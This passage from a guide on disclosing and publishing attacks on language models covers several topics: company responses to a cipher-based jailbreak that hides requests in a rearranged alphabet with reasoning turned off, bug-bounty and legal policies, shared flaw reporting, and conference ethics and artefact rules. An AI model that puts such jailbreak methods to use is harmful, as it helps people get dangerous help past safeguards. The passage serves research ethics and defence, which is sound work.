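| Anthropic | A report to the user-safety email address in April and again on 20 May, then a detailed report to a company researcher | No meaningful answer from the address; the researcher promised to circulate the report | Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, returns an error if a user tries to turn off its reasoning |
| OpenAI | A report through the content form on 20 May, then a full transcript and explanation | Engagement within days; support staff passed the findings to the responsible teams | None |
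| Google | Two reports through Gemini's built-in reporting tool on 20 May, with details and screenshots | None | By 5 June, Gemini 3 Flash gave shorter, less detailed harmful answers |

In Rivasseau's account, how companies responded had little connection to whether their models improved. OpenAI was the most responsive company, but Rivasseau reports no change to its model. Google never replied, but its model seemed to improve within about two weeks, possibly for reasons unrelated to the report. Rivasseau describes this improvement only as a loss of detail and gives no new success rate, so readers can't tell how much harder the attack had become.

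The change at Anthropic is more interesting because it is very similar to what Rivasseau's report had recommended to the company as the easiest defence, which was to force reasoning on. The attack needs the model's reasoning turned off, since a model that reasons will first decode the request into plain English and is then more likely to refuse it. Rivasseau wants to believe that the report played a part, but acknowledges that developers were already moving that way. The researcher is the only person known to have read the report, and Rivasseau doesn't date that exchange, so it's hard to judge whether Anthropic could have acted on the advice in time for the release.

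Even with this change, a developer can't train a filter on harmful requests in every rearrangement of the alphabet, because there are 26!, or about $4 \times 10^{26}$, of them. Rivasseau suggests training filters to detect attempts at secret communication, whether or not the content is harmful.

Rivasseau held the findings back until September, more than 100 days after the May reports and longer than Lent and colleagues recommend. Rivasseau will keep the code private until the attack no longer works. But the paper outlines the algorithm and its main settings, so a coding agent could probably rebuild much of it. The delay probably protected the companies more than withholding the code does now.

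### Which flaws developers want to hear about

Policy partly explains the difference between the two cases. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) collected the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public way to report a flaw. Among companies that provide models, only 8% lacked one. About 40% of all the companies ran a *bug bounty*, which pays for valid reports.

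Of the ten policies that mentioned extracting a model through queries, as Carlini and colleagues had done, nine accepted reports of it. Ten of the 14 that mentioned prompt injection accepted reports of it, but only three of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks accepted those. Google said it rejected jailbreak reports because jailbreaks affect only the user's own session and "fully mitigating" them may be infeasible. Meta excluded problems that nobody can reproduce consistently, and OpenAI excluded some that it can't fix directly.

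These reasons for not paying are understandable, since jailbreaks are plentiful and a bounty on every one could overwhelm the staff who check reports. But the harm is not always confined to the user's own session, because a user who gets help with a fraud harms somebody else. Companies seem more willing to accept reports of attacks that threaten their systems, customers or intellectual property than reports of attacks whose likely victims are strangers.

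OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March for flaws that don't count as ordinary security vulnerabilities. It covers prompt injections that hijack a user's agent, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways to bypass its account controls. It excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI runs periodic private campaigns for them on subjects such as biological risk. OpenAI may also reward a flaw outside the listed categories if it leads directly to harm and has a clear fix.

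OpenAI's bug bounty program requires a prompt injection to work at least 50% of the time. This reduces the number of flukes its staff must review, but attackers can do harm with less reliable injections. One that works 10% of the time would hijack about 100 agents if 1,000 of them read it. Authors with such a finding may get no bounty, but they still have a good reason to report it.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 per jailbreak, but only for new universal ones that draw out detailed answers about biological threats. Researchers must apply, and those accepted get free access to a test version of the latest model with its filters in place. They also sign a non-disclosure agreement and can't reveal any jailbreak, even one the company has already fixed, or the details of its safeguards without Anthropic's express consent.

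That condition lets the company postpone publication indefinitely, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to publish. Authors should get written consent to publish before joining the programme, or accept that the work may never appear.

Anthropic also has a public form for universal jailbreaks, again limited to biological threats. Rivasseau reports finding only the email address for reporting a jailbreak to the company. Part of the finding might have qualified for the form, because one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4, gave instructions for biological weapons. If the form was already available that spring, it was evidently hard to find. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) also closed its older programme for reporting security vulnerabilities and directed researchers to a new bounty, so an address copied from an earlier paper may no longer work.

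### Legal protection

Researchers who attack a commercial model may break its terms of use, and perhaps the law. A *safe harbour* is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of those that didn't. A policy that protects security testing may not protect work on jailbreaks, so authors should check whether it covers their planned attack.

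Lent and colleagues explain that the US Department of Justice told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research, but this is a guideline, not a legal exemption. It also doesn't stop a company from suspending a researcher's account, as OpenAI did to Limbach and colleagues, or from suing the researcher.

New laws may not help much. Disclose.io, which campaigns for security researchers, examined ten state bills on advanced AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). All ten regulate developers, and none has a safe harbour for security research that uses AI. Michigan's bill would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". A cautious developer might respond by also blocking legitimate testing, which can look like an attack.

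In January 2026, the bug bounty company HackerOne introduced a voluntary framework intended to give outside researchers legal clarity, including those who study safety and unexpected behaviour (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). It can protect researchers only from companies that adopt it. Asking for permission, as Carlini and colleagues did, is still the safest course for a risky experiment, but a company can refuse, and researchers who studied only what companies allowed would miss a great deal.

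### Sending one report to many companies

Several researchers have proposed a shared system so that authors don't have to find and fill in a different form for each company. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise the proposals of a paper with 34 authors. These include a standard flaw report, legal wording that developers could adopt to protect good-faith research, bounties for flaws, and a central body to pass reports to everyone affected. Longpre and Appel argue that many researchers report nothing or tell only one developer. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how a central body could sort the reports by tag. For instance, Meta could subscribe to reports about a particular Llama model, and a government agency could subscribe to those about cybersecurity.

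Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built part of this in *FLARE-AI*, after comparing 12 existing reporting systems and consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including the main developers. The systems had little in common. One OpenAI form had seven fields, while one run by the non-profit MITRE had 53. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Only two forms, from the CERT Coordination Center and Google, asked whether the researcher had already published the flaw or was about to, although the people who handle reports said they needed this information to decide which reports were urgent.

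Their own system, FLARE-AI, has one form with six required fields and up to 30 in all. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form stops and directs the person to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence may itself be a crime. Otherwise, the system produces a report that people and computers can read, which the researcher can download or send to any of dozens of developers, government agencies and flaw databases.

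A form like this would have saved Rivasseau from searching for three separate channels, though it couldn't have ensured a reply from Google. It speeds up the first of the five steps, but people at each company still have to confirm the flaw and decide what to do. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, which avoids creating a single collection of unfixed flaws that attackers could steal. Sending a working jailbreak to dozens of recipients is still risky, so a first report might leave out the prompts and offer them to companies that respond.

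Longpre and colleagues tested early versions of their reporting system with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws they had found. The team fixed the confusing terms and missing options that the tests revealed, but has not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### What a record of disclosure should contain

"We notified the developers" could describe both Carlini and colleagues' three months of work with the affected companies and a team's email to a general support address, sent the night before publication and never answered. Rivasseau's summary, that the author "engaged in a responsible disclosure process" with the companies, likewise applies to both OpenAI, which engaged, and Google, which did not respond. Readers can distinguish the two outcomes only because the paper goes on to give the details.

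Schwarz reports that the affected companies received prompts, model responses, experiment identifiers and descriptions of each mechanism. This is more informative than saying only that the companies were notified, because it shows they had enough material to try to reproduce the problem. But the account doesn't include the companies' names, any dates or any replies, so readers can't tell whether the companies had time to act or whether they did.

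A useful record can still be short. The imaginary team with several hundred working prompts might write the following, with invented details:

> On 3 March we sent the method and 20 working prompts to Company A's security team, and on 4 March we sent the same material through Company B's public form. Company A reproduced the attack on 12 March and asked for 60 days. Company B sent an automatic reply and did not answer two reminders. On 12 May we repeated our original test of 100 requests. The success rate had fallen from 62% to 9% against Company A's model and was still 58% against Company B's. We posted this paper on 4 June. Neither company asked us to leave anything out.

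This paragraph gives the recipients, the dates, the content, the responses and what changed. The channel matters because a security team and a support inbox are very different recipients. The dates show that both companies had about 90 days. The number of prompts shows that the companies received something they could test, and the paragraph distinguishes an automatic reply from a confirmation. Readers need the last sentence because companies sometimes ask for omissions, as OpenAI did with the size of GPT-3.5, and such an agreement may explain a gap in the results. For the same reason, authors should mention any non-disclosure agreement and any team member who works for an affected company.

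The repeated test is the step authors are most likely to skip, although it often takes little work. It should use the same requests, number of attempts and judge as the original, and authors should name the model version used in each test. Even then, a lower success rate doesn't prove that the report caused the change, because the company may have updated the model for another reason. Authors can ask the company and include its answer in the paper, or say that it didn't give one.

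If the authors notified nobody, the paper should give the reason, as *ADVERSA* does, so that readers can disagree with it. Authors who notified only some companies should also explain why, especially when the attack works on downloadable models whose developers they did not try to contact.

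## What conferences require

How much authors must disclose about releasing attack datasets and tools depends on where they submit the paper. Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, and each conference's organisers set the rules in a *call for papers*, the document that invites submissions. The four leading security conferences are USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (ACM CCS), and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). Machine learning conferences also publish many attacks on language models, and mostly rely on checklists and short statements.

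### How the rules developed

In *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues read 99 calls for papers from the four security conferences, the oldest from 1998. The first to mention ethics was USENIX Security's 2013 call, in one sentence. NDSS followed in 2015, and IEEE S&P and ACM CCS in 2017. No call referred to the Menlo Report, published in 2012, until IEEE S&P's did in 2022.

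For a long time, conference organisers hardly needed written ethics rules because reviewers met in one room, discussed every submission, and could raise ethical concerns before deciding. That became impractical as the conferences grew, and submissions have more than doubled since 2020. In 2021, a dispute broke out over the "hypocrite commits" study of the Linux kernel, which IEEE S&P had accepted. Interviewees in Hantke and colleagues' study cited this case more often than any other as a reason for formal procedures, although one thought it only sped up a change that was coming anyway.

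In 2022, IEEE S&P and USENIX Security each set up a research ethics committee to examine papers flagged by reviewers. One or two members read a flagged paper, question its authors through the submission site, and make a recommendation. The conference chairs then decide, since the committee can't reject papers. NDSS now has a similar committee, while ACM CCS leaves these cases to the chairs of its subject tracks.

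The committee sees only the papers that someone flags. It may therefore miss papers on attacks against language models, because their reviewers often work on jailbreaks themselves and may see nothing unusual in a public set of attack prompts.

USENIX Security made discussing ethics compulsory for its 2025 edition. Its *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2024) introduced new ethics guidelines, an extra page for discussing ethics, and an open science policy that required authors to make their results available or explain why they couldn't. Authors had to consider ethics thoroughly, but they didn't have to follow the guidelines precisely.

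The new requirement surprised many authors. Hantke and colleagues cite a rejection rate of over 20% in the first cycle, mainly because of missing ethics sections. USENIX Security rejects most submissions every year, so this figure presumably counts papers that the chairs rejected without a normal review. It doesn't measure how much unethical research the conference received, since even harmless papers broke the rule if they lacked the section, and a few bland sentences under the right heading might have been enough for a harmful paper to comply.

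### A mandatory analysis in 2026

USENIX gave authors much more precise instructions for 2026. Its *Announcement and Call for Papers* required an appendix titled "Ethical Considerations", up to one page long and placed straight after the main text. The appendix had to contain a stakeholder analysis unless authors justified another approach. It also had to cover the effects of both doing and publishing the work, including harms the authors had not managed to reduce.

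Authors also had to explain separately why they went ahead with the research and why they chose to publish it. This suits attack papers well, because a team may have had good reasons to look for a jailbreak but weak ones for posting the prompts.

When registering a paper, authors had to attest that they had read the rules, that they believed the research and their next steps were ethical, and that their appendix complied. "Next steps" included what they planned to do after publication, so a team that intended to release an attack tool six months later was also attesting that it believed the release was ethical. The chairs could reject a paper without review if the appendix was missing, inadequate or incorrectly titled.

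The USENIX guidelines also say that authors can't justify a decision just by pointing to similar papers, because circumstances differ and an action that once brought large benefits may bring few when repeated. They can't rely on approval from an institutional review board either, since USENIX doesn't expect boards to understand security research well. They also shouldn't choose the decision they want and then look for an argument to support it. USENIX adds that not publishing is sometimes the most ethical choice.

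Several examples in the guidelines apply directly to research on commercial models. Researchers who test a live service should consider what the tests cost its provider and how they affect other users, and should look for ways to shrink them. A team that breaks a service's terms of use must at least have weighed the risks of doing so, but may leave the details out of the submission. This concession is reasonable because a company can suspend the account of a team that admits to breaking its terms.

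Teams must also explain how they protected their own members. USENIX wants them to make clear that their most junior people could make decisions that were right for themselves. In this kind of research, that would include declining to read several hundred harmful answers.

USENIX expected authors to report a vulnerability to developers as soon as they discovered it, and in any case before submitting the paper. Authors who waited had to show why the delay was better for users or for people in general, or risk rejection. They also had to state whom they had notified and what came of it. Rivasseau kept a similar record of disclosure for the cipher attack. If a flaw affected many organisations, authors could go through a coordinating body such as CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

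### An optional one in 2027

USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), revised on 7 July 2026, no longer requires an ethics appendix, though it still strongly encourages one. Reviewers will continue to evaluate the ethics of every submission, and the conference may still reject a paper on ethical grounds. Papers that said too little about ethics could be rejected without review in 2026, but in 2027 the organisers may ask the authors for more information.

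USENIX expects most papers to use established research approaches and to need only "limited ethical analysis". It wants authors and reviewers to focus on new or substantive risks of harm. This is sensible for most papers at the conference, such as one on a faster way to find bugs in a program the authors wrote themselves.

USENIX's standard is harder to apply to attacks on language models. Suppose a team runs a well-known jailbreak method against a new model and collects several hundred prompts that work. The prompts are new and might be dangerous, but if the team considers only the method, it will write just two sentences on ethics. USENIX's wording covers risks that are new "and/or" substantive, so using a familiar method should not excuse the team from analysing a substantive risk from releasing the prompts. The 2026 guidelines, which USENIX still encourages authors to consult, support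 this reading because under them, precedent is not a sufficient argument.

The rule on notifying developers has also become weaker. The 2027 call sets no deadline for notification. Under the 2026 guidelines, authors are still expected to report a flaw before submission, but the call presents those guidelines as a resource rather than a rule.

Under the new call, USENIX scheduled the first decisions for 3 December 2026 and set the final paper deadline for 14 January 2027, so it is too early to count how many attack papers have dropped the appendix.

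### Open science at USENIX

The open science appendix remains mandatory, and authors must use it to explain why any artefact is missing. USENIX accepts papers on the condition that authors publicly release every submitted artefact that can be made public, and a separate committee checks that the final links work.

USENIX accepts that authors can't publish some artefacts, for reasons such as licensing restrictions, harm to the people studied, and "adversarial risk". It still asks authors to give these artefacts to the reviewers if at all possible, and to mark in the appendix which ones will stay private. A team that withholds working attack prompts from the public should therefore normally still share them with the reviewers.

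The 2026 call made acceptance conditional on the continued public availability of any artefact provided at submission. Taken literally, this meant that a team that showed its prompts to reviewers had to publish them, which gave cautious teams a reason not to show them. The separate rules on artefacts softened this by allowing restricted access to sensitive material. The 2027 call removes the problem by letting authors submit an artefact and say from the start that it will remain private.

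USENIX has also changed the reason it accepts for withholding material. In 2026, authors could hold back attack methods to prevent misuse until defences were in place. That temporary restriction suits jailbreaks poorly because they have no complete fix, so authors would have to withhold the prompts forever or guess when the defences were good enough. The new reason, "adversarial risk", has no end date. It is also much vaguer, and USENIX doesn't define it, so authors could cite it for almost any attack code they would rather not tidy up and release.

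Reviewers are the main check on authors' reasons for withholding artefacts. In its call for artefacts for the 2026 edition, USENIX required authors to justify any omission in detail when they submitted the paper. If the reviewers rejected the justification, the authors had to supply the artefact or the paper would not be published. A good reason for withholding one part did not cover the rest, so a team that withheld its exploits still had to release its ordinary source code.

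USENIX recommended putting the sensitive part on Zenodo, a public research archive that can restrict access to a deposit and let people request it. Authors could therefore keep an open repository and a closed one. USENIX would withdraw its acceptance of the paper if they put harmless material in the closed one.

Committee members who checked the artefacts had to keep them confidential and retain no copy afterwards. Even authors whose artefacts would stay private could ask the committee to test whether the code worked and whether it reproduced the paper's results. This is a good solution for the many restricted attacks whose success rates outsiders would otherwise have to take on trust, because at least two people with no stake in the paper can rerun the attack without the prompts becoming public.

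### The other security conferences

The other leading conferences have made different choices. The table below uses their latest calls: IEEE S&P's *48th IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy* for 2027, ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* for 2026, and NDSS's call for 2027. It also includes a smaller conference, Financial Cryptography and Data Security, using its *Ethics and Etiquette* for 2027. The *rebuttal deadline* is the date by which authors must answer reviewers' questions.

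| Conference | Ethics section | Harm analysis | Notifying developers | Artefacts | Grounds for rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | Optional appendix, strongly encouraged | Limited for established approaches, fuller for new or substantive risks | No deadline in the call; the 2026 guidelines expect notice before submission | Open science appendix mandatory; authors must release what they can | Ethical grounds, at the discretion of the chairs and reviewers |
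| IEEE S&P 2027 | Mandatory field in the submission form, then a section in the accepted paper | Detailed discussion of whether and how a new attack tool could cause harm | Strongly recommended by submission, required by the rebuttal deadline | Strongly encouraged; artefact review optional | Significant ethical or legal concerns, or failure to disclose a flaw |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Mandatory appendix if the paper may raise concerns, or if the authors are in doubt | Risks against benefits, with the steps taken to reduce harm | No date of its own; follows USENIX's 2026 ethics policy | Open science appendix mandatory; redacted or synthetic versions allowed | A missing appendix, or a central claim that reviewers can't check because an artefact is missing without good reason |
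| NDSS 2027 | Optional | Authors must anticipate harm from doing and from publishing the research | No date; for a serious flaw, authors should at least discuss their plan | Encouraged; artefact review optional | Ethical or legal concerns not adequately addressed, whatever the scientific merit |
| Financial Cryptography 2027 | No set section, but authors must give clear evidence of ethical conduct | No rule specific to attack tools | 45 to 90 days before publication; not required before submission | Not covered in the ethics policy | Significant ethical or legal concerns |

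NDSS lets authors leave out the ethics section if they believe their work raises no ethical issues. But it may reject a paper that fails to deal with such issues, however good the science is, so an attack paper that omits the section risks rejection if reviewers think there were issues to discuss.

IEEE S&P's *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026* required every paper to include an ethics section, which could just say "None". For 2027, authors instead fill in an ethics field on the submission site when they register the paper, and add the section only if the paper is accepted. They can still answer "None", but IEEE S&P now encourages them to explain how they reached that conclusion. Authors who use or study generative AI, including those who attack language models, must also complete a second field about that.

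IEEE S&P also publishes a short review with each accepted paper, listing the reviewers' reasons for accepting it and any remaining concerns. Readers could therefore learn from the paper itself if the reviewers still had doubts about a release.

ACM CCS takes its detailed ethics guidance from USENIX's 2026 policy, so that policy has become something of a shared standard, even though USENIX now treats it as advice. The 2027 *Call for Papers* for AsiaCCS, a smaller conference, follows the ACM CCS pattern, with an open science appendix for every paper and an ethics appendix for papers that may raise concerns.

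### How much time the deadlines give developers

These deadlines give developers quite different amounts of time. In the first cycle of USENIX Security 2026, authors had to submit papers by 26 August 2025 and final versions by 15 January 2026, so a company that received a report on the day of the submission deadline had 142 days before the final version was due. At IEEE S&P 2026, authors could wait until the rebuttal deadline to report to developers, which was 53 days before the final version was due in one cycle and 59 days in the other. Both periods are shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Lent and colleagues recommend, and IEEE S&P publishes final versions immediately.

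A team can obey IEEE S&P's rule and still give a developer less than two months' notice before publication. Financial Cryptography and Data Security, which adapted its rules from IEEE S&P's, avoids this by counting back from publication. This seems the better method, because what matters to the developer is how long it has before other people can read about the attack.

These periods have little effect if the authors post a preprint first. USENIX, IEEE S&P and NDSS all allow preprints during review, though NDSS discourages them. A team could email a company about a flaw on Monday, submit the paper on Tuesday and put it online on Wednesday. USENIX's 2026 guidelines warn that publicising a flaw before the developer has dealt with it can expose people to harm, but a firm rule would have to mention preprints.

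Authors who want more time before their paper is published can ask USENIX for an embargo. For the 2027 edition, an embargo would hold back a first-cycle paper until the symposium opens on 11 August, about seven months after the final version is due.

### Checklists at machine learning conferences

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist of questions and attach it to their papers. In the 2025 version, authors answered each question with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and gave a brief justification. NeurIPS rejected papers without the checklist, but authors could answer "no" if they had a good reason.

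Three of the NeurIPS questions concern releasing an attack. One asks whether the paper provides open access to its data and code. NeurIPS encourages this but accepts "no" as an answer, and says that reviewers can't reject a paper simply for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution. Another asks whether the authors discuss both harmful and beneficial effects on society. The guidance suggests ways to reduce harm, including gated release and publishing defences alongside attacks.

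The most relevant question is whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models that have a high risk of misuse. The guidance gives usage rules, access restrictions and safety filters as examples, and acknowledges that effective safeguards are hard to provide. Lou and colleagues answered this question with "not applicable".

The question's wording leaves some doubt about attack tools. It covers data and models, which include a set of working jailbreaks and a model trained to write them, but it does not mention code. An author could say in good faith that a program that generates jailbreaks falls outside the question, although it may be the part of the release most useful to someone who wants to misuse it. Adding "code" to the question would fix this.

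Most language processing papers go through ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics. On its Responsible NLP checklist, authors state whether they discussed the potential risks of their work, and the guidance includes malicious uses and adversarial attacks among its examples. They also state whether they discussed the licences of the material they used, whether they used it as its creators intended, and whether their own release is compatible with the original access conditions. For data, they state whether they checked for personal information and offensive content.

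These questions would catch a team that openly posted prompts from a gated dataset, which a general question about ethics might miss. But the checklist has no equivalent of the NeurIPS safeguards question, and no question about whether the authors notified the developer of a model they broke. A separate ethics section is optional.

ICML, another large machine learning conference, has required an impact statement since 2024. For work whose consequences are those of machine learning in general, it offers a ready-made text in which authors acknowledge many possible consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". This text saves time when a paper proves a theorem about optimisation, but it is plainly unsuitable for a jailbreak generator. Fang and colleagues wrote their own statement about misuse for their system, which rebuilds attacks from papers.

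ICLR, the third of the large machine learning conferences, asks authors to accept a code of ethics when they submit, which includes a duty to avoid harm. An ethics statement of up to a page and a statement on how others can reproduce the work are both optional.

A checklist makes it harder for authors to overlook a subject and lets readers compare answers across papers. But authors can give a one-word answer to a question that needs an argument. Saban's answers on misuse, for example, covered the failed browser attacks but not the successful attacks on coding agents. A stakeholder analysis demands more thought, but authors can write a page of it without mentioning the prompts in their repository.

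### Where openness and restraint pull apart

USENIX Security's 2027 rules require authors who withhold their attack prompts to give a reason in the mandatory open science appendix. Authors who publish the prompts must list them there, but they don't have to explain why publishing them is safe, because that discussion belongs in the optional ethics appendix. Reviewers can still ask for an explanation, but the written rules make releasing the prompts easier than withholding them.

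This default makes sense for most security research, where the usual problem is that authors withhold their code without good reason. For attack prompts, tools and altered models, USENIX could instead ask authors for one sentence justifying their decision to release or withhold them. NeurIPS already does roughly this for data and models with its safeguards question, which requires an explanation from authors who release something dangerous.

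USENIX in 2026 and IEEE S&P in 2027 require final artefacts to be stored in an archive that guarantees permanent access, and neither accepts GitHub. This prevents the common problem of a paper's code disappearing when a student graduates, but authors who discover a year later that their tool is popular with fraudsters may be unable to withdraw it. Starting with restricted access is safer for anything they have doubts about, because they can open the deposit later.

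Artefact review can favour openness more than the main call for papers does. IEEE S&P awards badges to papers whose artefacts pass inspection. It accepts a delayed release, for instance for an exploit under embargo, but expects every artefact it reviews to become public eventually and won't evaluate proprietary artefacts that never will. A team that plans to keep its jailbreak prompts private permanently would therefore probably not get them independently checked there, although USENIX offered such a check in 2026. At NDSS, artefact review is optional and takes place after acceptance, so authors can withhold material without affecting the decision on the paper.

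USENIX and ACM CCS want authors to share artefacts with reviewers through anonymous links that don't track visitors, because a log of visits could reveal who the reviewers are. Authors therefore can't tell whether anyone other than the reviewers has downloaded dangerous material such as attack prompts. ACM CCS threatens to remove reviewers who misuse an artefact from the committee and ban them from future submissions, but it can only do so if the misuse is discovered.

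Encrypting the file would help, but ACM CCS asks authors to describe in the open science appendix how reviewers can get each artefact, including any credentials. This helps explain why the UniAttack team put a password in its appendix.

The scientific criteria add to the pressure. ACM CCS expects papers on attacking machine learning to show that an attack is practical and works on more than one model. USENIX asked for a similar account in 2026. These are good tests of whether a finding matters, but they also favor attacks that would do more harm if leaked and that require authors to notify more companies. Neither conference asks for more caution as an attack becomes more general.

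The imaginary team with several hundred working prompts would therefore face different demands depending on where it submitted:

- At USENIX Security, it would be expected to show the prompts to the reviewers and could keep them from the public by citing adversarial risk. It would need a separate reason to withhold the code.
- At IEEE S&P, it could withhold both, since sharing is only encouraged. It would have to discuss how the attack could cause harm and notify the companies before the rebuttal deadline.
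- At ACM CCS, it could give reviewers a redacted version of the prompts. If it removed only the harmful requests, the result would satisfy the rule and still contain most of what a misuser needs.
- At NDSS, it could keep everything private and write no ethics section, at the risk of rejection if a reviewer objected.
- At NeurIPS, it could answer "no" to the question about open access and explain why. This would be harder if the prompts were themselves the contribution. In 2024, the NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks expected people to be able to obtain the data without a personal request to the lead researcher, which rules out the common offer to email prompts to anyone who asks.

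A team could also choose a conference by its rules, or submit to another after a rejection. One researcher told Hantke and colleagues about a paper that one of the four leading security conferences rejected on ethical grounds and another then accepted.

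## Writing a statement that a reader can check

An ethics statement can satisfy a conference's rules and still give readers nothing to check. Several researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed warned that too many rules would encourage mere compliance, with people getting language models to write their ethics sections. A language model can produce a fluent page about beneficence and justice for any jailbreak paper. But to judge the release, readers need to know when the team wrote to a developer and what the developer answered, and a model can't report those details accurately unless the team supplies them.

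### Stakeholder analysis step by step

Davis and colleagues wrote their guide to help researchers with the start of the analysis, which is working out whom a study affects. The 2026 guidelines from USENIX supply the rest. Together they give this procedure:

1. List everyone whom the study itself affects, then everyone whom its publication affects, now or later.
2. Write down the possible benefits and harms for each. Harms include violations of rights, such as privacy, even when nobody loses money or suffers distress.
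3. State what the team did to reduce each harm.
4. State the harm that remains.
5. Explain why the team went ahead with the study and, separately, why it decided to publish.

A study and its publication often affect different people. Running an attack on a commercial chatbot affects its provider, its other customers and the team members who read the harmful answers. Publishing the attack affects people who would misuse it, their victims, businesses that built services on the model, and researchers who want to test defences.

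Davis and colleagues offer a starting list of 13 types of stakeholder. They call some *direct*, because they take part in the research or run the systems it studies, and the others *indirect*. This distinction matters less than including adversaries on the list. In worked examples from their own papers, Davis and colleagues count adversaries as direct stakeholders in a tool for finding flaws in network software but as indirect ones in a study of memory errors, though they list the same two misuse risks for both.

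The first list of affected parties is rarely complete, so Davis and colleagues recommend returning to it as the analysis goes on. Their example of an interview study on software signing includes standards bodies, whose guidelines might lose credibility because of the findings. Authors who consider how a fraudster would use a jailbreak prompt will add the person who receives the fraudulent email, and perhaps the bank that has to refund the money.

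*Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) proposes a more detailed version called *ethics modeling*. Researchers list what each stakeholder has to lose, then consider each decision twice, once assuming nobody attacks and once assuming somebody does. The first case is useful for attack papers because researchers writing them tend to think only about misuse. Even if nobody misuses a set of attack prompts, someone might download it without expecting its contents, or a developer might respond with a filter so strict that it blocks harmless requests.

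Davis and colleagues also warn that ethics rules must not discourage research on attacks, since criminals and hostile governments don't follow them. They want reviewers to consider harms to real stakeholders rather than "overblown hypothetical ones". That's fair, but authors should apply the same standard to benefits. The claim that "the community will build better defences" is as hypothetical as "criminals could misuse this" until the authors explain who would build those defences and how.

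Authors may find the remaining harm the hardest part to write about, because describing it can look like admitting wrongdoing. If a team later discovers that its work did unexpected harm, USENIX wants the team to document that too, along with anything it did to remedy the harm. But admitting a harm doesn't excuse it, and in its 2025 guidelines USENIX called it unethical to foresee that an activity might do harm, do it anyway, and then document how other researchers could avoid the harm.

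### When outcomes and rights point different ways

Authors can decide by weighing harms against benefits, by asking whether they would violate anyone's rights, or both. These approaches often lead to the same decision, but Kohno and colleagues constructed a case in which they don't.

In a hypothetical case, researchers find a security flaw in a wireless medical implant. The manufacturer has gone out of business, so nobody can fix the flaw. Many patients already have the implant, and others are still receiving it. To keep the moral question simple, Kohno and colleagues stipulate that nobody will ever exploit the flaw, even if it becomes public, and that other researchers would learn nothing from it. The researchers can either tell nobody or tell the government, the healthcare industry and the public.

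Weighing the outcomes favours keeping the flaw secret. Nobody will exploit it, so a warning would protect no one. A warning would also lead some patients to refuse the implant or have it removed, even though it adds ten years to a patient's life. Others would keep it but live in fear of an attack.

In a rights-based analysis, the researchers should disclose the flaw even if most patients would prefer not to know. Patients have a right to make an informed decision about a device in their own body, and researchers who stay silent make that decision for them.

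Kohno and colleagues don't choose between the two answers. Like USENIX, they warn researchers against picking a decision first and then justifying it, which would be easy in a case like this. They also acknowledge that real cases offer more options. For instance, the researchers could leave the decision to a regulator, which could word the warning to avoid alarming patients. If exploitation were possible, both analyses would change, because disclosure might lead to attacks that harmed patients and violated their rights.

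A similar conflict could arise if a team found a reliable jailbreak for a downloadable model that many small businesses use to answer customers. The developer couldn't change the copies already in use. Keeping the jailbreak secret might reduce misuse, but the businesses would be relying on a safeguard that doesn't work, and they arguably have a right to know.

In this case, the team can publish the warning without the attack by reporting how often the safeguard fails and on what kinds of request, but withholding the prompts. Businesses would then have most of what they need to decide whether to keep using the model. Some of the conflict remains, because misusers also learn from the warning that there are attacks to find. USENIX asks authors in this position to explain their choice and justify any assumptions about what is likely to happen.

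### Checking a real statement

*ContextualJailbreak* presents a program that searches automatically for jailbreaks. Its ethics statement follows USENIX's 2026 policy closely. The statement covers five groups of stakeholders: model developers, users, organisations that rely on the models, society at large, and the research team. It also goes through the four principles of the Menlo Report and considers violations of rights as well as tangible harms. The table sorts the main claims in the statement and the open science appendix by whether a reader could verify them.

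| Claim | Can a reader verify it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The team releases its code and settings but not its database of successful templates | Yes | Anyone can inspect the repository for as long as its anonymous link works |
| The harmful requests come from a public benchmark | Yes | Anyone can compare them with HarmBench |
| Automatic scoring reduced how much harmful text people had to read | Partly | The release includes the automatic judges, but the team doesn't say how many answers people read anyway |
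| Team members took part on an informed basis | No | The team doesn't explain what it told them or whether they could decline tasks |
| Only the affected developers receive the template database | No | The team gives no company names, dates or replies |
| The expected benefits outweigh the remaining risks | No | The team doesn't spell out the assumptions behind this judgement |
| The team would favour restricting the release if evidence suggested net harm | No | The team doesn't say what evidence would be enough or who would look for it |

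The claim about sharing the templates with developers matters most to anyone worried about misuse. The paper tests models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba, with very different results. Of 40 attacks developed against an open model, 28 worked on GPT-5 but only seven on Claude Opus 4.7. A reader can't tell whether Anthropic counts as an affected developer, or whether any company had received the templates when the paper came out. The paper could make the claim easy to check by adding two sentences that name the developers and say when each received the templates.

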